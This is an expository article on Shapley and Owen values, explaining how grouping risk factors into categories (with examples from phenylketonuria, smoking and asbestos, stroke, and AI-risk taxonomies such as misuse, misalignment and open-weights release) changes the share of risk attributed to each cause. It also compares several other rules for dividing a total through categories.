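# Owen values and how grouping risk factors into categories changes their attributed shares

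## Sharing a risk among causes that interact

The Owen value is a rule for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it, after someone has sorted them into groups. It comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how to split what several players achieve together. The same arithmetic can divide the risk of a harm among its causes, such as a gene and a diet, cigarettes and asbestos, or the various ways artificial intelligence might do damage. Each cause is assigned a percentage of the risk. When causes interact, these percentages are partly a convention rather than purely a measurement, and the way someone grouped the causes can be part of that convention.

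### Two causes that do nothing alone

Phenylketonuria (PKU) is a metabolic disease that leads to intellectual disability. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, use it to show how causes combine. A person develops PKU only if they have both a mutation in the relevant genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, an amino acid in ordinary food. Because almost everyone eats phenylalanine and few people carry the mutation, genes account for nearly all the variation in who falls ill. PKU therefore counts as a classic genetic disease, even though it is treated by changing the diet.

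Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, prefer to say that the gene causes 100% of PKU cases and the diet also causes 100%, and they see nothing wrong with a total of 200%. By the same count, a house light has 500% causality, because it needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source. How much of the variation in PKU each cause explains depends on how common the causes are. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, about another planet where everyone has the mutation but only some people eat the amino acid. Diet would explain 100% of the variation there, whereas here it seems natural to attribute all of it to the gene, even though the disease works in the same way on both planets. On the paper's view, no cause of an outcome is more of a cause than the others.

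Some philosophers would disagree with this. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the everyday practice of asking which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. But even if causation comes in degrees, the PKU case offers little basis for comparing the two causes, because removing either the gene or the diet eliminates every case and neither produces any cases alone. If the shares have to add up to 100%, somebody must therefore choose a rule for dividing them. No fact about the disease rules out assigning everything to the gene because it is rare, everything to the diet because people can change it, or half to each.

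### The value function

Stating a sharing rule exactly requires knowing how large the harm would be under every combination of causes. The causes that are to share the total are called *factors*. The *value function*, written v(S), is the modelled risk when only the factors in the set S are present. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that v is zero for the empty set, so v measures risk above the baseline that remains when all the factors are absent. If the whole PKU risk is 1, then v(gene) = 0, v(diet) = 0 and v(gene and diet) = 1.

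Most real causes do some harm alone and more together. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, work with lung cancer rates that Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986 for smoking and asbestos:

| Exposure | Lung cancer risk | v (risk above baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12% | 0 |
| Smoking only | 0.95% | 0.83 points |
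| Asbestos only | 0.67% | 0.55 points |
| Both | 4.51% | 4.39 points |

The two separate effects add up to 1.38 percentage points, and the joint effect is more than three times that. A simple way to assign shares is the but-for test from law, which gives each factor the share of the risk that would vanish if that factor alone were absent. For a worker with both exposures, removing smoking reduces the risk from 4.51% to 0.67%, a fall of 85%. Removing asbestos instead reduces it to 0.95%, a fall of 79%. The two shares add up to 164%, a milder form of the PKU problem.

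None of these numbers describes what would have happened to one particular worker, since nobody can observe the same person with and without asbestos. A value function consists largely of estimates of what would happen if some factors were absent, so it depends on the assumptions behind those estimates. Luo and colleagues assume that no hidden third factor causes both the exposure and the disease. In a larger example, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) analyses stroke risk using data on patients and matched controls from INTERSTROKE, a study in 32 countries. The researchers had to decide how ten risk factors, including smoking, diet, stress and high blood pressure, affect each other. A better diet may prevent some strokes directly, and it may also lower blood pressure, which leaves less for a later blood-pressure programme to do. They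 therefore drew a causal diagram and simulated populations in which chosen sets of factors had always been absent. Someone who drew the arrows differently would get a different v, even before dividing the risk among the factors. For a harm that has not yet happened, there are no cases to count, so v has to come from a model or from expert judgement.

### The Shapley value

Suppose we add the factors one at a time and attribute to each the risk that it adds. If smoking comes first, it adds 0.83 points and asbestos then adds 3.56. If asbestos comes first, it adds 0.55 and smoking then adds 3.84. The total is 4.39 either way, but each factor adds much more risk when it comes second. Ferguson and colleagues describe the same pattern for removal, where a single factor's contribution depends on which others have already been removed, but the contributions always sum to the same joint effect.

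The *Shapley value* removes the dependence on order by averaging. A factor's Shapley value is the risk it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the factors could arrive, with every order counting equally. With two factors there are two orders:

Smoking: (0.83 + 3.84) / 2 = 2.335 points

Asbestos: (0.55 + 3.56) / 2 = 2.055 points

These sum to 4.39, as they should. In the PKU case, each factor adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets one half. Epidemiologists call the corresponding quantity an average attributable fraction. They usually think of removing causes, while game theorists think of adding them, but the average is the same because every order of removal is an order of addition reversed.

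For n factors the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the share of factor i, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of factors in S. The second bracket is the risk that i adds when exactly the factors in S are already there. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which that happens: the s earlier factors can come in s! different sequences, the n − s − 1 later ones in (n − s − 1)! sequences, and there are n! orders in all. With ten factors that means 3,628,800 orders, though only 1,024 different sets. Ferguson and colleagues sample orders at random instead of going through all of them, and recommend at least 1,000.

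In 1953, Lloyd Shapley justified averaging over all orders with equal weight by showing that only this rule, now called the Shapley value, meets a certain set of conditions. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, a 2025 paper, lists four. The shares must add up to the total. Two factors that add the same risk in every situation must get the same share. A *null factor*, one that never changes the risk whatever else is present, must get nothing. And if the risk is the sum of two separate risks, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in the two.

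The condition about equal factors is probably the most debatable one when the factors are causes of harm. Under it, only the value function counts, so a company that knowingly exposed its workers and a gene that nobody chose get equal shares if they affect that function equally. A court might reasonably want a different division. Luo and colleagues mention *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, in which the UK Supreme Court attributed full responsibility for a claimant's mesothelioma to occupational asbestos, although that exposure had raised the risk to only about 1.18 times the background level.

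Their own method starts from individual workers. Some would get cancer only with both exposures, some from either one, some from smoking but not asbestos, some from asbestos but not smoking, and some regardless. A sole active cause gets all the responsibility, and two active causes get half each. Luo and colleagues then average over the possible kinds of worker, also assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone. Smoking gets 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57%, and the worker's baseline vulnerability the remaining 2.66%. The first two figures are exactly the Shapley values above, 2.335 and 2.055, divided by the total risk of 4.51. They match because the Shapley value also gives each exposure half, both for a worker who needs the two together and for one who would get cancer from either, and by the fourth condition an average of Shapley values is the Shapley value of the average.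 For the same reason, the incidence rates are enough to calculate the shares, even though we can't tell from them how many workers of each kind there are.

### Interaction terms

A second way to write the Shapley value makes it easier to see what a change of grouping could alter. Start with the risk that each factor produces alone. Then take each pair and ask how much risk is left over once the two separate effects are gone. For smoking and asbestos that is 4.39 − 0.83 − 0.55 = 3.01 points. This leftover is the *interaction term* of the pair, the part of the risk that appears only when both are present. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi. Larger sets work in the same way:

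Δ(S) = v(S) − the sum of Δ(T) over all smaller sets T inside S

For a single factor, Δ is the risk that factor produces alone. Every value function breaks down into Δ terms in exactly one way, and these terms add up to the whole risk (*The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, 2026).

The Shapley value divides each term equally among the factors in it:

φᵢ = the sum of Δ(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain i

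where |S| is the number of factors in S. To see why, imagine a risk that consists of a single term, so that nothing happens until every factor in S is present. In any order of arrival, the last of them to come adds the whole risk and the others add nothing. Each is last equally often, so each gets an equal share on average. Any other value function is a sum of pieces like this, and the fourth condition allows one to divide the pieces separately and add up the results. Smoking gets its own 0.83 plus half of 3.01, which is 2.335 again. Rothman's light, which needs five things at once, gives a fifth to each.

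In an invented example with three factors, A alone produces 2 units of risk, A and B together add 6 more, and A, B and C together add another 3. No other factor or combination adds any risk.

| Term | Size | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

An interaction term can also be negative. If either of two causes alone produces a risk of 1, and the two together also produce 1, their interaction term is −1. Half of that term goes to each cause, so each cause's share is 1 − ½ = ½.

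Equal division is a choice here too. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules that split each interaction term by other weights, and the shares under any of them still add up to the total. All these rules give the same result for the first row of the table, because a term with only one factor goes entirely to that factor. They can differ only on the other two rows, so they would all give the same shares if the causes of a risk did not interact.

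### Factors, categories and the AI case

Analysts usually sort a long list of factors into groups. A *category* is a set of factors that someone groups together before dividing the total, and a *taxonomy* assigns every factor to exactly one category. Ferguson and colleagues sort their stroke factors into behaviour, physiology and pre-clinical disease. They do this to fix the direction of the causal arrows rather than to divide a total, but the result is still a taxonomy. They put high blood pressure under physiology and diabetes under pre-clinical disease, though another doctor might well have put the two together.

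Writers on AI risk often use three broad categories. *Misuse* is harm from people's malicious use of AI. *Misalignment* is harm from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. *Structural risk* is harm from the conditions in which people build and use AI, such as racing between developers. *Risk Decomposition*, an online introduction, uses the first two and a related third, "systemic risk", which covers disruptions and feedback loops that arise as AI becomes part of other complex systems and responsibility spreads over many actors. It also notes that the categories can blur, for example when a system with the wrong objectives causes damage through its connections to the wider economy.

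*Open-weights release* is the publication of a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Like the diet in PKU, it causes harm only in combination with another factor: a person with malicious aims, a flaw in the model that its developer can no longer correct in every copy, or a competitor who rushes to keep up. Most of its share of a modelled risk would therefore come from interaction terms. Because the other factors in those terms belong to three different categories, an analyst could argue for placing open-weights release in any of them.

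A factor's Shapley value does not depend on its category, because the formula contains no categories. Moving open-weights release from misuse to structural risk changes the two category totals but not any factor's share. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the factors of each category arrive one after another. Regrouping can therefore change how often a factor arrives after the other factors in an interaction, and so how much of that interaction term it receives.

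## The Owen value: dividing between categories, then within them

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the players can arrive, including orders that place close allies far apart. In *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, Owen (1977) modified it for games where some players are more likely than others to act together because of "personal or political affinities". His version first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. When the total is a risk, the players are the risk factors and the groups are the categories of a taxonomy.

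### The two stages

The earlier example has terms of 2 units for A alone, 6 for A and B, and 3 for all three factors. These give v(A) = 2, v(A and B) = 8, v(A and C) = 2 and v(A, B and C) = 11, while B and C produce nothing without A. The Shapley values were 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Suppose an analyst puts A and B in one category and C in another.

The first stage treats each category as a single player, and the category's Shapley value is its total. The category of A and B adds 8 if it comes before C and 11 if it comes after, so its total is (8 + 11) / 2 = 9.5. C adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its total is 1.5.

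The second stage divides the 9.5 between A and B, using what each could have obtained without the other. *Two-step Shapley-solidarity value for cooperative games with coalition structure* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the calculation as replacing the category with a part of it, playing the game between categories again, and recording the part's Shapley value. If A replaces the category, it adds 2 whether it comes before or after C, so its Shapley value is 2. If B replaces the category, it adds nothing in either position, so its Shapley value is 0. The value for A and B together is the 9.5 from the first stage.

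These numbers define a game within the category, and a second Shapley calculation divides its total. A adds 2 if it comes before B and 9.5 if it comes after, so A gets the average, 5.75. B adds 7.5 if it comes after A and 0 if it comes before, so B gets 3.75. The final shares are 5.75, 3.75 and 1.5, which add up to 11.

Giménez and Puente (2017), in *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value*, explain the second stage as a negotiation within each union, which here is a category of risk factors. Each subset of members claims what it would get from dealing with the other unions if the rest of its own union had left. A factor therefore gets a larger share of its category's total if it adds more in combination with other categories. Some other two-stage rules divide that total using only what the category's factors produce among themselves.

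### The formula and the allowed orders

Both stages fit into one formula, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give in an equivalent notation:

Owᵢ = Σ Σ [ r! (c − r − 1)! / c! ] × [ s! (b − s − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

Here c is the number of categories and b is the number of factors in i's category. The first sum runs over every collection of r other categories, and Q is the set of factors in that collection. The second sum runs over every set S of s other factors from i's own category. If the categories are put in random order, the first bracket is the chance that exactly those r categories come before i's. The second bracket is the chance that exactly the factors in S come before i inside its category. The third is the risk i then adds.

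The Owen value is again a factor's average contribution over orders, but only those that keep the factors of each category together. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, needed a measure of what each player is worth in a given grouping to study which groups would form. Fukuda (2002), in *Apex Gameにおける提携形成の動的分析*, a Japanese paper on coalition formation, describes their measure as a player's average contribution over the orders that the grouping allows, and credits the definition to Owen.

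For three players with two in one group, Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, lists four allowed orders. In the example, these are A B C, B A C, C A B and C B A. A adds 2, 8, 2 and 11 units in them, an average of 5.75, as before. The grouping rules out A C B and B C A because C comes between A and B. C adds 3 units when it comes last, after both other factors are present, and nothing otherwise. It comes last in two of the six possible orders and two of the four allowed ones, so the grouping raises its average from 1 to 1.5.

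If all the factors are in one category, or if each has a category to itself, the grouping rules out no orders and the Owen value equals the Shapley value. Other groupings can rule out most orders. Twelve factors can arrive in 479,001,600 orders, but only 82,944 of those keep three categories of four together. The formula uses v only for sets that split at most one category, including some of its factors but not others. Here that means 176 of the 4,096 possible sets. The modelled risk for every other combination, such as half of one category with half of another, has no effect on any factor's share.

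### The 1/(m × k) rule

Writing the risk in interaction terms gives a much shorter formula. As with the Shapley value, we can consider each term separately. If a risk consists only of a term on a set T, the last factor of T to arrive adds all of it. Let m be the number of categories that contain at least one factor from T, and let k be the number of T's factors in i's category, including i.

When categories arrive as blocks, the last factor of T must belong to whichever of these m categories comes last. Each of the m is last equally often, so i's category is last in 1/m of the allowed orders. Within that category, i comes after the other members of T in 1/k of the orders. It therefore adds the whole risk in 1/(m × k) of them, and gets that fraction of the term. Adding up the terms gives:

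Owᵢ = the sum of Δ(T) / (m × k) over all sets T that contain i

where m and k depend on both T and the taxonomy. In words, each interaction term goes in equal parts to the categories it touches, and each category divides its part equally among its own factors in T. In the example, A gets its own 2, half of the 6 it produces with B, and a quarter of the last 3, because that term touches two categories and A's category has two of its factors. This makes 5.75 again.

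For a single three-way term of 12 units, the possible taxonomies give these shares:

| Taxonomy | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three apart | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A with B, C apart | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A with C, B apart | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| B with C, A apart | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A factor gets 4 if all three factors share a category or if no two do. It gets 3 if it shares a category with one of the others, and 6 if the other two share a category without it. The value function and each factor's role in producing the risk are the same in every row.

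Factor i's share of a term does not depend on how many factors another category contributes to it. Giménez and Puente show this with six players in the unions {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}. If a payoff of 1 requires players 1, 2, 4 and 6, then players 1 and 2 get 1/6 each. If it also requires player 5, they still get 1/6 each. Only player 4's share falls, from 1/3 to 1/6, because it now splits its union's third with player 5. Under the Shapley value, the shares of all four original players would fall from 1/4 to 1/5.

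A category's total is always its Shapley value in the game between categories. Casajus and Kohl (2013), in *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, prove this by adding up the contributions of a group's members in each allowed order. Moving a factor to another category changes that game, which is why Naudot and colleagues warn that group scores under different partitions are not directly comparable. A rise in the misuse total after someone moves a factor into that category doesn't mean that misuse has become more dangerous.

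### When grouping matters, and by how much

Grouping has no effect on terms with only one or two factors. With one factor, m and k are both 1, and the factor gets the whole term. With two factors, m = 1 and k = 2 if they are in the same category, and m = 2 and k = 1 if they are not. The product is 2 either way, so each factor gets half. Grouping can therefore change a factor's Owen value only through interactions of three or more factors. Smoking and asbestos would keep their earlier shares under any grouping, and so would the factors on a much longer list if they interacted only in pairs. Moving a factor to another category would still change the category totals, but only because its share would now count toward the new category.

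For larger terms there is a limit on how far a share can move. Suppose a term has t factors, with t at least 2. Factor i's category contains k of them, which leaves t − k for other categories. Those can touch at most t − k further categories, so m is at most t − k + 1, and m × k is at most

k × (t − k + 1).

The two numbers in this product add up to t + 1 whatever k is, so the product is largest when they are as close to equal as possible. Its maximum is ⌊(t + 1)²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. An analyst can reach this maximum by putting about half of the term's factors in i's category and giving each of the rest its own. The minimum of m × k is 2, reached when i is alone and all the others share one category. It can't be 1, since i would then be the only factor in the term. So i's share of the term lies between 1/⌊(t + 1)²/4⌋ and 1/2.

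| Factors in the term | Smallest share | Shapley share | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/30 | 1/10 | 1/2 |

Rothman's house light needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a grid and a power source all at once, so the Shapley value gives the bulb a fifth of the credit. If the other four form one category and the bulb is in its own, the Owen value gives the bulb half. If the bulb shares a category with the wire and the switch, while the grid and the power source each have their own, it gets a ninth. The bulb's share is 4.5 times as large under the first grouping as under the second, although the light works the same way in both.

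These limits apply to each term separately. A factor's total share changes less if most of its risk comes from acting alone or in pairs. Only 3 of the 11 units in the example come from a three-way term. Across all the taxonomies, A's share stays between 5.75 and 6.5 units, and C's between 0.75 and 1.5. C's share can double because all of its risk comes from the three-way term. If a factor belongs to several terms of three or more factors, a regrouping may raise its share of one and lower its share of another. A grouping that gives a factor a larger part of a negative term reduces its total share.

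The changes can also average out. Casajus proved in *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance* (2009) that the Shapley value is the expected Owen value when the taxonomy is drawn at random with probabilities that don't depend on which factor is which. In the table for the 12-unit term, each factor gets 3 twice and 6 once across the three taxonomies that put two factors together, which averages to its Shapley value of 4. An analyst with no reason to group any factors rather than others could therefore use the Shapley value. But experts who write taxonomies usually have such reasons, and if they tend to group the same factors, averaging over their taxonomies won't give the Shapley value.

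### Conditions that single out the Owen value

Owen showed that his rule is the only one that meets five conditions. Three carry over from the Shapley value: the conditions on the total, on null factors and on sums of two risks (additivity). The other two replace the condition that factors with equal effects get equal shares. Two such factors must get equal shares if they are in the same category, and two categories must get equal totals if, taken as wholes, they add the same risk in every situation.

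Casajus and Kohl show how these conditions lead to the 1/(m × k) rule without mentioning orders. Additivity lets us treat each interaction term separately. Factors outside T are null in that term, so they get nothing, and neither do categories that contain no factor from T. The categories that contain one are interchangeable, because the absence of any of them prevents the whole risk, so each must get 1/m. The k factors inside one of these categories are interchangeable for the same reason and must split that 1/m equally.

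The Owen value does not guarantee equal shares for factors with identical effects if they are in different categories. In the 12-unit example, A, B and C have identical effects because none does anything without the other two. But when A and B share a category, C gets twice as much as either of them.

Giménez and Puente analyze a vote in which seven players have 50, 21, 20, 19, 13, 9 and 3 votes and a proposal needs 68. Players 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable because the small differences between their vote counts never affect the outcome. Without any grouping, each of them has a Shapley value of 2/15, or about 13%. If players 2 and 3 form a bloc with player 5 and the others stay single, the Owen value gives players 2 and 3 5/36 each, about 14%, and gives player 4 a third. The bloc has 54 votes, player 1 has 50 and player 4 has 19, so any two of these three can pass a proposal and the remaining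 players have no influence. Player 4 gains exactly as much as player 1 loses, although neither joined a bloc.

One could try to avoid this result by requiring equal totals for only some interchangeable categories. He and colleagues do this in three new sets of conditions, but the Owen value is still the only rule that satisfies each set. They require equal totals only for categories that are "highly mutually dependent", meaning that no factor in one adds anything until every factor in the other is present. Their example is a group of large manufacturers and a group of powerful sales firms that need each other to earn anything. In the first set, they make up for the weaker requirement with a condition on pairs of games that have the same total. Roughly, if every active category is indispensable in both games, and so is every active member of a given category, then the members of that category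 must get the same shares in both. This applies to players 1 and 2 in the six-player example above.

Even under the weaker requirement, C gets twice as much as A or B in the 12-unit example. Neither A nor B adds anything without C, and C adds nothing without both of them. The category of A and B and the category of C are therefore highly mutually dependent, so each must get 6 units. Anyone who thinks C should get 4 units has to reject both the weaker requirement and the original one.

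The second set replaces additivity with the requirement that a factor's share depend only on what the factor adds to combinations of whole other categories and part of its own. The third includes the condition that removing a null factor from the list doesn't change any other factor's share. This is useful for long lists of suspected causes, because an analyst who includes a harmless item under misuse doesn't distort the other shares.

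### Causes do not bargain

In the voting example, it seems reasonable that players 2 and 4 get different shares, because player 4 can negotiate separately with player 1 or with the bloc, and player 2 has given up that freedom. Zou and colleagues report that Owen interpreted his unions as "bargaining blocks". The shares fit this interpretation, since players 2 and 3 each gain slightly from the bloc and player 5's share rises from 1/30 to 1/18, which gives all three a reason to join. Hart and Kurz built their theory on such incentives. According to Fukuda, they treated the Owen value as each player's payoff and looked for groupings that no set of players could gain by leaving together.

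Risk factors such as asbestos and silica dust don't benefit from being grouped together, and they can't choose their category. The analyst chooses the categories, usually for reasons that have little to do with their members' interests. When the players are causes, the two-stage division therefore needs a justification that doesn't rely on those interests.

Naudot and colleagues face the same difficulty with machine learning models, where the players are input features such as a patient's age or a sensor reading. They recommend the Owen value when some combinations would never form in practice. For causes of harm, the corresponding reason would be that the factors in a category arise together or that people remove them together. If a factory closes, for example, all its exposures end at about the same time, while the local diet and smoking habits stay as they were. It then makes sense to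 measure the effect of asbestos with smoking either fully present or fully absent, and to leave out, as the Owen formula does, combinations of half the factory's exposures with half the neighbourhood's habits.

This is probably the best reason for using the Owen value on causes, but it applies only when the factors in a category arrive close together but can also occur separately. If the factory's exposures always start and stop at the same moment, the category total still has a clear meaning, but the division within the category depends on situations that never occur, such as asbestos without the dust. If the exposures come and go independently, there is no reason to exclude the orders in which a factor from another category arrives between them.

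Even when factors arrive in blocks, the Owen value gives equal weight to every order of the blocks. Ferguson and colleagues' stroke factors include behaviour and physiology, and a poor diet can raise blood pressure. An analysis that follows how the disease develops would therefore put behaviour first, but the Owen value counts the opposite order just as often.

Factors that arise together may be hard to remove together. People who grow up in the same surroundings may take up smoking and poor eating habits at around the same age, but a tobacco tax affects only the smoking. Explaining how the harm arose and planning how to prevent it could therefore call for different taxonomies. For any given taxonomy, the formula gives the same shares for both purposes, because reversing an allowed order always gives another allowed order.

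The reason does not apply when the categories only record that some factors resemble each other. Naudot and colleagues mention grouping by source and by similarity of meaning. Readings from one sensor will disappear together if the sensor breaks, which is a reason to treat them as a block, but two features with similar meanings could come from different instruments and fail at different times.

A second possible justification concerns how finely the causes are listed. Suppose PKU required the gene and two separate ingredients in the diet. The Shapley value would reduce the gene's share from a half to a third, because the diet would now be two entries instead of one. Under the Owen value, if the two ingredients share a category, the gene keeps its half and each ingredient gets a quarter. This is an advantage when the entries in a category are parts of a single cause. But someone still has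 to decide what counts as a single cause, and grouping similar things into a category doesn't settle that.

Neither justification clearly supports putting open-weights release under misuse. A developer can keep a model's parameters private, but people with malicious aims will exist either way. Keeping the parameters private would affect the risks from misalignment and from racing between developers too, so the release doesn't come and go with the factors of any one category. An analyst can still put it under misuse because the harms look alike, but the Owen value is then calculated as if causes with similar harms arrive together.

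## Other ways to divide a total through categories

Agreeing on a taxonomy does not settle the shares, because several rules besides the Owen value also divide a total through categories. Most of them give different shares from the Owen value in a small example. Factors a and b share a category, and c has one to itself. The whole risk is a single interaction of 12 units between a and c, so v is 12 when both are present and 0 otherwise, and b is a null factor. The Owen value gives 6 units to a, 6 to c and nothing to b, the same as the Shapley value. *A two-step Shapley value in a cooperative game with a coalition structure* (Kamijo, 2007) uses this game with a total of 1 to show where its rule differs from the Owen value.

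### Each category on its own

*Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Drèze, 1974) introduced the oldest of these rules. It gives each factor its Shapley value in a game that contains only the factor's own category. The factors in an interaction term therefore share it equally if they all belong to one category, and otherwise the term is left unassigned. In the example, a and b produce nothing without c, and c produces nothing alone, so all three get 0 and the 12 units stay unassigned.

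Aumann and Drèze prove that only this rule meets their four conditions. Three are versions of Shapley's conditions on null factors, sums of two risks and factors with equal effects. The fourth requires the shares in each category to add up to the risk that category produces by itself. It replaces the requirement that all the shares add up to the whole risk, which this rule does not always meet.

The loss can be large. If smoking and asbestos are in separate categories, they get only the 0.83 and 0.55 points that each produces alone, and the other 3.01 of the 4.39 points, or 69%, go to neither. In a single category they get their full Shapley values. Grouping therefore changes the shares here even when factors interact only in pairs, whereas it never changes Owen values in that case. In the earlier example with terms of 2, 6 and 3 units, A's share ranges from 2 units when it has its own category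 to 6 when all three factors share one, while its Owen value stays between 5.75 and 6.5.

Aumann and Drèze had in mind groups that keep their proceeds separate. Their example is the world's academics, who are divided by country. American universities could probably hire all of a small country's professors at higher salaries, but the professors stay at home for personal reasons. A grouping can then represent considerations that v omits because they are hard to measure or because everyone agrees to exclude them from the bargaining. Causes of harm aren't separate in this way, since a worker's smoking and asbestos exposure damage the same lungs.

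The rule still has the practical advantage that an analyst can calculate each category separately, so someone who studies workplace exposures needs no figures on smoking. The analyst can also report the unassigned part on its own line, as interaction between categories, instead of dividing it by convention, but its size depends on the taxonomy. In the example with 11 units, it is 0 if all the factors share a category, 3 if only A and B do, and 9 under any other taxonomy.

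In *The proportional partitional Shapley value*, Alonso-Meijide, Carreras and colleagues (2014) also treat the categories as isolated, but divide what each one produces in proportion to its members' Shapley values in the full game. If A and B share a category, their 8 units would split 4.8 to 3.2 instead of 5 to 3. The three-way term would still not be assigned to any factor.

### Whole categories only

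An analyst can also calculate the Shapley value of whole categories, which is the first stage of the Owen value, and stop there. In the example, each category gets 6 units. This method gives no shares for individual factors, but it needs few estimates because three categories have only eight combinations to model, however many factors each category contains.

The totals depend on how many categories the analyst counts. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study this problem in the valuation of training data, where a supplier can inflate its valuation by splitting its batch of data into several groups. They call this a "shell company attack". *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a minimal example in which two suppliers each start with half the value. One of them then registers again under two names with complementary data.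 Each of the three names gets a third, so that supplier's share rises to two thirds. The paper also proves that a rule that gives registered names their exact Shapley shares can't always prevent this kind of gain.

Splitting a category can change its total share, even if the analyst doesn't intend it to. Suppose 12 units of risk arise only when misuse and misalignment are both present, so each category gets 6. If the analyst splits misuse into two categories and the harm needs both halves, all three categories get 4, and the misuse total rises to 8. If either half is enough together with misalignment, each half gets 2 and misalignment gets 8, so the misuse total falls to 4. The Owen value has the same category totals, so it has the same weakness.

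Adding up the ordinary Shapley values of the factors in each category would avoid this, because a factor's Shapley value doesn't depend on how the factors are grouped. But the category totals would then depend on how finely the analyst splits the factors, as with the two dietary ingredients in the PKU example.

### The nested Shapley value

Like the Owen value, the nested Shapley value gives each category its Shapley value and then divides that total among the members. The difference is in the second stage. Chantreuil and Trannoy (1999), in *Inequality decomposition values*, introduced a refinement of the Shapley value for nested income sources, to divide the inequality of incomes among sources such as wages and pensions. Kamijo's two-step Shapley value, which appeared in a journal in 2009, is the same rule. His formula is

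Nᵢ = Shᵢ(K) + [ Sh(K) − v(K) ] / b

where K is factor i's category and b is the number of factors in it. Shᵢ(K) is i's Shapley value when only the factors in K exist, Sh(K) is the category total, and v(K) is the risk that the category produces by itself. The bracket is what the category gains from interactions with the rest, and every member gets an equal part of it. Since Shᵢ(K) is the Aumann–Drèze share, the rule amounts to that share plus an equal part of the gain. Zou and colleagues call it an "interpolation" between the approaches of Owen and of Aumann and Drèze.

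Sastre and Trannoy (2000), in *Shapley Inequality Decomposition by Factor Components*, write the economists' version with factorials. To a source's Shapley value within its category they add

[ (b − 1)! / b! ] × [ Sh(K) − v(K) ]

Because b! is b times (b − 1)!, the first bracket equals 1/b, so the two definitions agree. In the worked case, with earnings and capital income in one category, the factor is one half, which matches Kamijo's formula.

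In the example, a and b produce no risk without c, so v(K) is 0 and their Shapley values inside the category are also 0. The category total is 6, so a and b split the gain of 6 equally. The shares are 3 for a, 3 for b and 6 for c. Factor b gets a quarter of the total risk, although adding b never changes the risk.

Kamijo proves that his rule is the only one that meets five conditions, three of which are also on Owen's list. The other two explain the result for b. The first guarantees a null factor a zero share only if its category doesn't interact with the others. The second requires equal shares for two factors that have the same effects inside their category, even if their effects in combination with outside factors differ.

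The nested value differs from the Owen value in how it divides an interaction within a category. Both rules give each category 1/m of an interaction that spans m categories. The Owen value then divides that part among the k members of the category that take part in the interaction, while the nested value divides it among all b members. The two rules agree when every member takes part, so A and B, which are in one category, would get 5.75 and 3.75 units under both.

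Under the nested value, however, regrouping can change the shares of a pair of risk factors. Suppose an analyst puts asbestos in a category with a harmless dust, and smoking in another category. The Owen value still gives asbestos 2.055 points, but the nested value gives asbestos 1.30 and the dust 0.75. With nine harmless substances in the category alongside asbestos, the nested value gives asbestos only 0.70 points and each of the others 0.15.

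### Solidarity between members

Calvo and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Solidarity in games with a coalition structure*, defend this rule by arguing that when players outside a group join or leave the game, every member of the group should gain or lose the same amount. They compare the group to a married couple who have promised to stay together "for better or for worse".

The Owen value does not satisfy this condition, as they show with a game about gloves in which only complete pairs have value. If their small quantity is 0.1, player 1 has 0.9 of a left glove, player 2 has 0.9 of a right glove, and player 3 has 0.1 of each. When players 1 and 2 form a group, their Owen values are 0.45 each. If a fourth player joins the game with 0.1 of a left glove, that player gets nothing and the group's total stays at 0.9, but player 1's value falls to 0.425 and player 2's rises to 0.475. Under the nested value,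 both would stay at 0.45.

A couple might well prefer the nested division, but the newcomer's left glove makes player 2's right glove more useful in some combinations. If the players were causes of harm, the change in their Owen values would reflect a change in how they interact, and an equal division would hide that change.

The same paper notes that the other members of a group gain by expelling a null member whenever interactions with outsiders add to the group's total. In the example, a's share doubles from 3 to 6 once b has its own category. When the members are causes, a larger share is usually unwelcome, so someone who wanted to make a look less important could add harmless entries to its category. Under the Owen value, these additions would not lower a's share.

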